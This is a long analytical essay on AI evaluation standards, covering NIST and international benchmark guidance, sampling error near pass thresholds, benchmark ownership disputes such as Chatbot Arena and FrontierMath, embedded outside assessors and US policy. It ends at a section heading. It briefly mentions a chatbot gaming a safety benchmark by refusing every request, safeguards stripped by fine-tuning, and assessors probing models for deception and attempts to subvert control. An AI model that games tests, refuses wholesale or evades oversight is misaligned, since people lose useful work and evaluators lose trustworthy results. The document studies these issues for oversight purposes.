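NIST's newest proposal leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A TEVV-Athlon is an assessment that an organisation builds for its own purposes from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure.

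Marks (2026) lists the draft's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The fraud-screen examples here are invented.

1. **Articulate and organise.** The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. A benefits agency might want to know how often its screen flags honest claimants and whether caseworkers catch the mistakes.
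2. **Define and construct.** It works out what to measure and how. The agency might choose the false-positive rate and the share of false flags that caseworkers correct, and design a test for each.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the assessment. The agency could try the screen on past claims that investigators have already checked, then give caseworkers a month's trial with it.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It interprets the results for the people who have to decide. The agency might find that the screen works well on ordinary claims but that it tested too few self-employed claimants to know about them.

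An overall pass mark could easily hide the finding in the last stage. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks management often needs such uncomfortable answers, and reports that the draft warns about Goodhart's law. The draft recommends using several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions, instead of relying on benchmarks alone.

NIST took comments until 6 October 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published a revised version.

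### Good process, bad system

One objection to specifying process is that an organisation can follow every step and still put a bad system into use. An agency with a 5 per cent limit on false flags could test its screen properly, approve it at 4.8 per cent and wrongly flag 480 of every 10,000 honest claimants. NTIA accepts the objection. It says that leaving out thresholds helps with "future-proofing", but that compliance then does not prove that an organisation has managed its risks acceptably. It argues that separate laws or regulations should set the norms. This is reasonable, but somebody outside the process still has to choose the thresholds.

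A second reply is that numerical standards also let bad systems through, such as the chatbot that does well on AILuminate by refusing every request. A reviewer who had to ask what the evaluation didn't test would notice this problem at once. Marks wants that question answered before anyone relies on a result, along with three others: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose its measurements, and which assumptions or limitations affected the results.

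But people can game a process too. In Marks' experience, organisations get very good at showing that they completed an assessment, but not necessarily that they assessed the right risk. Finishing the form becomes the goal. Goodhart's law applies to paperwork as much as to benchmarks, and writing a convincing risk assessment is probably easier than making a system more accurate. Gasser and colleagues partly anticipate this by calling for periodic independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives, but the two requirements in the table include neither.

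Self-built assessments are also hard to compare. Suppose one vendor reports a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent and another reports 2 per cent. The first tested on simple claims from its own archive and counted only the flags that survived human review, while the second tested on difficult claims with no review. The second vendor may well have the better product, but a buyer can't tell from the two figures. A buyer could solve this for itself by building one assessment and testing both products with it. But a small council probably can't afford to, and a hundred councils with different assessments couldn't combine what they had learned.

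### Does certification change results?

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, so there has been little time to see whether certified organisations build better AI systems, though older management-system standards have a longer record. NIST (2026) gives examples of how researchers could evaluate the impact of AI standards.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were much more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, though total injury costs did not. These are real outcomes, but they don't show whether the companies' products got better, which is what a buyer of AI would care about.

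A study of ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart, comes closer. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it has firms set their own objectives and puts no limit on results. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. The researchers in both studies could not assign certificates at random. They tried to allow for this, but some of the difference may still come from better-run firms being keener to apply.

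The ISO 14001 result is probably the best support here for procedural standards, but those facilities already had to obey pollution laws, and inspectors could check whether they did. The management system helped them comply with those laws. An agency that screens for fraud with no legal limit on false positives has no comparable requirement to meet, so the finding may not carry over.

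## The case for agreeing on measurement before setting limits

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer nurses' questions about drug doses, and a standard requires it to answer at least 90 per cent of test questions correctly. One laboratory tests a vendor's chatbot and reports 92 per cent, while another tests the same chatbot on the same questions and reports 88. The vendor will quote the first laboratory, so the limit's main effect is to send business to that laboratory.

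People who want to agree on measurement first think that when competent evaluators get different results from the same system, nobody can tell whether a product that passed is better than one that failed. They think many AI thresholds would have this problem today. They would start with test-method standards, which have no pass mark, and add limits once evaluators get about the same result.

The same problem affects developers' claims about their own models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

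When two results disagree, readers often can't find out why. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the failures. Four papers on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. Eight papers on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) averaged 0.38, and none disclosed the cost of running the model. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

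### NIST AI 800-2

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI systems. NIST took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, and international guidance from July cites the January draft.

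Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's three parts practice by practice. The first part covers defining the objective and choosing a benchmark that fits it. One choice is whether to measure typical or extreme behaviour, since a high-stakes risk assessment may need the best or worst case instead of the average. For the dose chatbot, the 8 per cent of wrong answers could be harmless refusals or tenfold overdoses, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

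The second part is about running the test. Evaluators design a protocol, from the wording of prompts to the scoring, guided by four principles: comparability, external validity (whether the result holds outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation. They document their settings, including how many times the system attempts each item. They can also check how much the score changes when they reword the prompt. The draft then covers tracking results and finding common bugs.

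In the third part, on analysis and reporting, NIST asks evaluators to state how uncertain a result is and to qualify their claims. It suggests considering publishing results for individual items as well as the total, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With transcripts, the hospital could see whether the second laboratory's 88 per cent came from bad answers or from a harness that couldn't parse good ones.

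The Princeton researchers like this structure but think the draft focuses too much on accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One fails the same 30 tasks every time, and the other fails a different 30 on each run. Most benchmark reports would give both agents the same score, even though a hospital could keep the first away from the tasks it can't do but couldn't do the same with the second.

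In the researchers' own study of 14 models, with five runs per task, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary, and current models are much more capable than the ones they tested. Their criticism also complicates the case for agreeing on measurement first, because evaluators have to agree on which properties to measure, and that is partly a judgement about what matters.

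### What the international guidance adds

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's first list of agreed practices in February. NAAIMES's fuller guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came in July. It builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice to third-party evaluators, organisations that test systems they did not build and do not sell.

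In its advice on comparability, NAAIMES separates the scoring of answers from the way the tester gets the system to produce them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, but how far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the question. If the hospital wants to know which product works best with its own fixed prompt, every product should get that prompt. If it wants to know what each product can do at its best, the tester should adapt the prompt to each one, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The two laboratories may have disagreed because they were answering different questions.

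Adapting the prompt is part of elicitation, and it creates a new way to get a misleading score. Suppose a tester tries 40 prompts on the same 500 items and reports the best result. Even if the chatbot's true accuracy is 90 per cent with every prompt, the luckiest prompt could easily score 92. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which the tester uses to see how the model behaves;
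- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, for trying out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which the tester uses only for the final result.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large supply of items can tune on a smaller share.

NAAIMES also wants evaluators to record the settings that affect a score, such as how much reasoning effort the model uses and whether its safeguards are on. Evaluators should also record which company hosts the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

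The rule for combining repeated attempts can matter even more. Suppose the chatbot has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, so its average score is 60 per cent. If the tester gives it five attempts at each question and counts the question as passed when at least three are right, the score is about 68 per cent. If one right answer is enough, the score is about 99 per cent. The last rule may suit a test of whether a model could ever produce dangerous instructions, but a nurse needs the first answer to be right.

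The guidance has large gaps. It doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much AI helps a person do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will work on further practices next, particularly for agents.

### From a score to a claim

Two laboratories can agree on a score and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief based on their paper *Measurement to Meaning*, proposes three questions for checking a claim about a model. One of its examples is the claim that a model has general graduate-level reasoning because it did well on GPQA, a science benchmark.

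**What is the claim?** The claim is about reasoning in general, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a construct, something abstract that nobody can measure directly. They contrast it with a criterion, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which a tester can measure directly.

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only about 65 per cent right.

**Does the evidence support the claim?** Salaudeen and colleagues break this question down into five kinds of validity:

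- Content validity is about coverage. GPQA would have to cover many types of reasoning, but it covers questions in three sciences.
- Criterion validity is about agreement with an established measure. The developer would have to compare the model's GPQA score with its results on other reasoning tests that people already trust.
- Construct validity is about whether the test measures the intended ability. A model might do well because it remembers facts or is good at multiple-choice tests.
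- External validity is about other settings. The result would have to carry over to logic puzzles or philosophy, for example.
- Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the result. A hospital that believed the claim might give the model work that nobody had tested it on.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that GPQA scores largely fail to support the claim, but mostly support a narrower one, that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. They describe their ratings as subjective, so another panel might rate some of the five differently. It would still be hard to infer the model's ability in all reasoning from its results in three sciences.

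So even a test-method standard has to include the claim, or a legislator could attach a limit to something the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Four properties for European evaluations

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) proposes an expert taskforce to maintain standards for these evaluations and outlines four properties the evaluations should have.

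| Property | Meaning | Examples of supporting practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validity | The result is true in the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method | Randomise the order of questions; check for test items in the training data |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Involve experts in the subject; use strong elicitation |
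| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give a consistent result | Release data and code securely; document the computing environment |
| Portability | Different organisations can run the evaluation on their own equipment | Write software that works with any model |

A test can have one of these properties without the others. The dose chatbot might get the same score every time on neatly written exam questions but do badly when nurses type abbreviations. That test would be reproducible but have poor external validity. Paskov and colleagues give a real example from Meta's safety testing of Llama 3. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but not what happened after someone removed its safeguards, which can be done cheaply by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). The result was therefore a poor guide to the risk from a model that anyone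 could download and change.

NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires evaluations to demonstrate three of the four properties: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It doesn't list portability among the requirements, although portability makes it much easier for a second evaluator to check the first one's result.

### How far practice falls short

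*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A team of 29 experts used a common set of questions to record what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators claimed from the results.

About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a vague or contested definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. For the rest, readers had no statistical test to show whether a difference between two models' scores, such as 92 and 90 per cent, was more than luck.

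The review covers benchmarks published at conferences, so it doesn't show how well government institutes or AI companies run their own tests. But outside evaluators often use public benchmarks, and NAAIMES expects most of these evaluators to start by surveying what is available. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon to be measured, preparing for contamination (test items in the training data) and justifying the claim that the benchmark measures that phenomenon.

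### Sampling error around a threshold

The missing statistics matter most when a score is close to a limit. Suppose the dose chatbot passes 460 of 500 items, or 92 per cent, and the limit is 90. The 500 items are a sample of the questions nurses might ask, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.92 × 0.08/500), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 89.6 to 94.4 per cent.

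The interval includes values below 90, so the test hasn't established whether the chatbot meets the limit. A chatbot with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would pass 460 or more items about one time in thirteen. The standard therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof. If the vendor must prove that the product meets the limit, this chatbot fails for now. If the regulator must prove that it doesn't, the chatbot stays on sale.

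If the score stayed at 92 per cent, increasing the test to about 710 items would raise the bottom of the interval to 90. (The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for scores near 100 per cent, would require about 865.) But the score could change on a longer test, so even if the chatbot's true accuracy is 92 per cent, a 710-item test has only about an even chance of showing that it is above 90. The tester needs about 1,500 items for a four-in-five chance.

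All these figures assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 500 items consist of 100 patient cases with five questions each. If the chatbot misunderstands a case, it will probably get several of its questions wrong, so each extra question about that case adds less information than a question about a new patient. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per case and r is the correlation between answers within a case. With five questions and a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles. The 500 items then provide only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the tester needs about 1,420 items instead of 710.

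| Test with a measured score of 92 per cent | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- |
| 150 independent items | 87.7–96.3% |
| 500 items in groups of five, correlation 0.25 | 88.6–95.4% |
| 500 independent items | 89.6–94.4% |
| 1,500 independent items | 90.6–93.4% |

The row for 150 items shows the trade-off in careful elicitation. If the tester tunes the prompt on 70 per cent of a 500-item benchmark, as the Network's guidance suggests, only about 150 items remain for the final result. The score is then free of tuning bias but much less precise.

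Repeating the same items is not a full substitute for adding new ones. The NIST draft separates the variation between attempts from the variation between items, and repetition reduces only the first. If the chatbot always gets the same 460 items right, ten attempts at each item will produce 4,600 passes out of 5,000. A tester who treated these as 5,000 separate items would report an interval of 91.2 to 92.8 per cent and approve the chatbot, although the correct interval is still 89.6 to 94.4 per cent.

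*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) handles this kind of structure with generalised linear mixed models, which are regression methods that can account for differences between items. It tests them on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, which published the work, they often gave a more precise estimate of the uncertainty than current techniques.

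A statistical model can't fix a bad answer key, though. If 10 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, the chatbot's true score could be anywhere from 90 to 94 per cent, even before accounting for sampling error. The Princeton researchers found such errors in a customer-service benchmark. When they removed the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success, because the original test had counted some correct, confident answers as overconfident mistakes.

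### The objection from delay

Measurement can always be better, so a rule that limits must wait for good measurement could postpone them forever while companies keep releasing models. NIST's record gives this objection some support. Its January draft apparently hasn't been finalized, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on another draft in November, with a deadline of 22 February. (Uplift is how much an AI system improves what a person can do.)

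Governments can also agree on a method without letting anyone else use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public.

Supporters of agreeing on measurement first can reply that a limit without an agreed test also leaves the decision to the company, only less visibly. If the hospital's standard specifies only a 90 per cent score, the vendor can allow five attempts at each question, and a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time could pass with a score of 99 per cent.

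Agreeing on measurement first is a good reply to proposals that set a number without a method, but the argument is weaker against setting both together, as MLCommons did with AILuminate. A measurement also only has to be precise enough for the decision at hand. If a chatbot that gives dosing advice answers 30 of 50 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 46 to 74 per cent, but entirely below a required score of 90 per cent. A regulator could reject that product today without first settling how to account for correlated questions, which would matter for a product that scored 92 per cent.

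A measurement is also hard to plan without some idea of the limit. About 50 items are enough to show that a chatbot with a score of 92 per cent is above 80, but showing that it is above 90 takes hundreds more. According to UK AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, similarly advises evaluators with few resources to establish first what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step.

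The case for waiting to set limits is strongest for tests of agents and dangerous abilities, where evaluators are still working out what to measure and a small change in elicitation can reverse the result. It is much weaker for a limit on the share of honest claimants that a fraud screen flags. An agency can measure that share now if it is willing to check the cases, and a provisional limit would give it a reason to start.

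## Who writes, owns and revises evaluation standards

Suppose a government sets a provisional limit on how often a fraud screen may flag honest claimants. Someone has to write the limit and the test method, someone has to hold the past claims that testers run through the screen, and someone has to decide a year or two later whether to change the limit or the method. One organisation can hold all three powers, or three organisations can hold one each.

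Any one of these powers is enough to weaken a standard. A vendor that owns the test claims can train its screen on them, however strict the written limit is. A vendor on the committee that revises the limit can argue for a looser one every year, even if it has never seen the claims.

| | Who writes the document | Who owns the test data | Who decides on revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal standards bodies, such as ISO | Committees of experts from national bodies | Usually the laboratory or company that applies the standard | The national bodies, by vote |
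| Governments | An agency, sometimes after public comment | The agency, which may classify the data | The agency |
| Industry consortia, such as MLCommons | Working groups of members and outside experts | The consortium | The consortium |
| AI companies | Their own staff | The company | The company, at any time |
| Third-party evaluators | The evaluator | The evaluator, unless a funder has bought the data | The evaluator, within its contracts |

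Formal standards bodies mostly publish methods, so they seldom hold test data. MLCommons, by contrast, writes, owns and revises the AILuminate benchmark. Its members include Google and Meta, which build the kind of chatbots it grades. MLCommons keeps the official prompts from developers, which limits what members can gain from their position, but members can still argue about what should count as a hazard.

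### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU's AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It gives no number and no test. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular topics.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts.
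3. National standards bodies comment on each draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. The law then presumes that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The Commission starts the process and makes the final decision, but standards bodies write the text. If they deliver nothing usable, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications".

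CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. That October they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, with a target of the last quarter of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its first national vote could be published without a second one. The first draft to go out for national comment, at the end of October 2025, was prEN 18286, a procedural standard on quality management systems. Drafts on more substantive matters, such as accuracy and bias, were further behind.

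According to the National Law Review, legislators then postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. In practice, a technical committee had considerable power over when the law applied, although nobody had given it that power. The delay can be explained without bad faith, because experts from many countries were trying to agree on questions that researchers haven't settled, and most of them had other jobs. But a company that wanted more time before the duties applied stood to gain from continued disagreement.

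The EU also has a dispute about who owns the standards documents. Standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and sell copies. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit groups that had asked the Commission for free copies of four toy safety standards. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. A claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud screen would have the same interest in reading the standard that the screen passed.

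### NIST's Zero Drafts

NIST controls the early drafting of some standards. In its Zero Drafts project, which it started in March 2025, it publishes an outline of a possible standard, collects public comments and writes a first full text, the "zero draft". It then gives the text to private standards bodies, which can develop it into a voluntary standard under their own rules. The early topics included documentation of models and datasets, and AI testing.

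This should save the committees some time, since debating an existing text is usually quicker than writing one from scratch. It also lets people contribute who couldn't spend three years on a standards committee. A tenants' group, for example, can send NIST four pages of comments in an afternoon.

But the public comments before the draft goes to the private body, which decides the final text. Suppose the tenants' group persuades NIST to require separate error rates for each demographic group. The committee that receives the draft can delete the requirement, and the group would have to join the committee to object. NIST could object there too, but it could not veto the deletion. The Commission, by contrast, can refuse to recognise a harmonised standard that leaves out something it asked for.

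### The argument over borrowed authority

Formal standards bodies are slow, so companies have written their own tests. Abdu and Jacobs object to how these tests gain authority. They argue that in most fields people first agree on a standard and then evaluate whether a product meets it, whereas in AI the evaluation comes first and replaces the agreement.

They identify three ways a benchmark gains authority by resembling a standard. Standards look neutral, so the benchmark looks objective. Experts write standards, so the people who wrote the benchmark look like experts in its subject, even if they are machine-learning engineers and the subject is child safety or elections. Standards apply to everyone, so people assume the benchmark works equally well for all groups.

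One of their examples is Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared AI with aircraft and cars, said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and asked for money for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and giving the industry's own experts a central role in it. They may be right about the effect, but a company's interest in an argument is a reason to check it rather than reject it. The claim about testing was true, and people with no commercial interest in AI also make it when they argue for agreeing on measurement first.

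Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want the procedures for writing both to represent the public interest. They don't think making benchmarks more like standards would be enough, because formal standard-setting has its own problems. Powerful companies have pushed for complicated standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, and have influenced the research behind standards through funding and committee seats.

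Yoo draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history and prefers private, voluntary bodies, partly for their speed. Their members know the technology, and competition among them provides some discipline, since a rule written to suit one vendor will annoy the others. Companies can also ignore a voluntary standard that doesn't work.

How well rivals check each other when setting a standard depends on whom a bad standard harms. Plug manufacturers and their customers all want plugs that fit. But every vendor of fraud screens would prefer a loose limit on error rates, so vendors can't be expected to check each other on it, and the people harmed by the errors have no part in setting the limit. Setting standards quickly can make this worse. Abdu and Jacobs describe how small consortia of companies, which appeared around the 1980s, produced standards faster by leaving out wider deliberation and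 serving a narrower set of interests.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over who controls a benchmark concerns Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings, as chess federations do with game results. The leaderboard has no fixed set of test items, so the valuable data are the visitors' prompts and votes.

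*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few large companies could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

This can raise a score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good and each private rating has a standard error of 8 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will then be about 16 points too high on average, purely by chance. In a small test of this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and the ratings came out 17 points apart.

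They also found that access to the data was very uneven. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

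LMArena replied that any provider may submit models for private testing, and that the leaderboard isn't unfair to the others when one provider chooses to submit more. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a separate, fixed benchmark with an AI judge, so the gain there doesn't show how far a model would rise on the Arena itself. It added that a model's public rating reflects new votes cast after its release.

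The last point is a good answer to the problem of luck, because a lucky variant will fall back as new votes come in, but it doesn't address selection. If one of the 27 variants really pleases Arena voters more, perhaps because it is chattier, it will keep its advantage however many people vote. Something like this happened with Llama 4. Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which reached second place in April 2025. The version that the public could download came 32nd when LMArena added it.

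Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result. But the number of private variants is on record, and LMArena mostly defended the practice by saying it was allowed. LMArena wrote the rule, decided when to change it and held the data, and it depended on large developers to keep submitting models.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, paid for by a developer whose models it tests. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned the problems from professional mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024. At first the best models solved under 2 per cent. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. After that announcement, Epoch AI disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

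OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that it was withholding a set of problems from OpenAI to check this. Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to disclose the funding earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying or who would see their work.

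In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better harness, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. If someone independent had owned the problems, though, outsiders would have had one fewer explanation to consider.

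OpenAI's money may have made the benchmark possible, since good problems are expensive. But a developer can pay for a test without owning it. Epoch AI could have kept the solutions to itself and named the funder on the first day without spending more on mathematicians.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers invited outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun to receive "employee-like" access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

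The six-person METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster.

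METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator ought to see it.

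OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception. An outside organisation is now examining the quality of a developer's tests as well as the scores. Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain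 the limits it worked under.

These terms are narrower than OpenAI had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September.

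Both schemes give outsiders more access than a public benchmark can. But the developer chooses the assessors, agrees the scope and can end the arrangement, so an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Federal and state action in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government early access to advanced models for 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts. National security agencies are to build classified benchmarks to measure what a model can do in cyberattacks. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers to provide it before release.

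This is a substantive standard with a threshold, which critics of voluntary frameworks have been asking for. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party with the technical expertise to catch mistakes has a role. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

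There are good reasons to classify test items that describe how to attack a power station, but the reasons for keeping the procedure's rules secret are less clear. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies left out of the White House briefing on the unpublished framework would find it hard to decide whether to take part. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, dated 9 September 2026, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework.

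On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it formalises self-regulation by the industry.

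The accord doesn't define who may carry out the external assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could get a favourable report by agreeing a narrow scope with a firm that had helped to design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai's company sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from such rules, but readers can confirm the omission in the accord itself.

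The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a congressional discussion draft from June, has sections on NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and on audits by "independent verification organizations". IFP, a think tank, has proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

Several states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to report how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments. New York has the RAISE Act, and Connecticut has Senate Bill 5. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects auditors of frontier models to work rather like accounting firms, investigating and verifying safety protocols. Under SB 53, however, developers still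 choose their own thresholds, so a regulator can only check whether a company followed its own framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys further proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry.

### Four proposals for sharing the work

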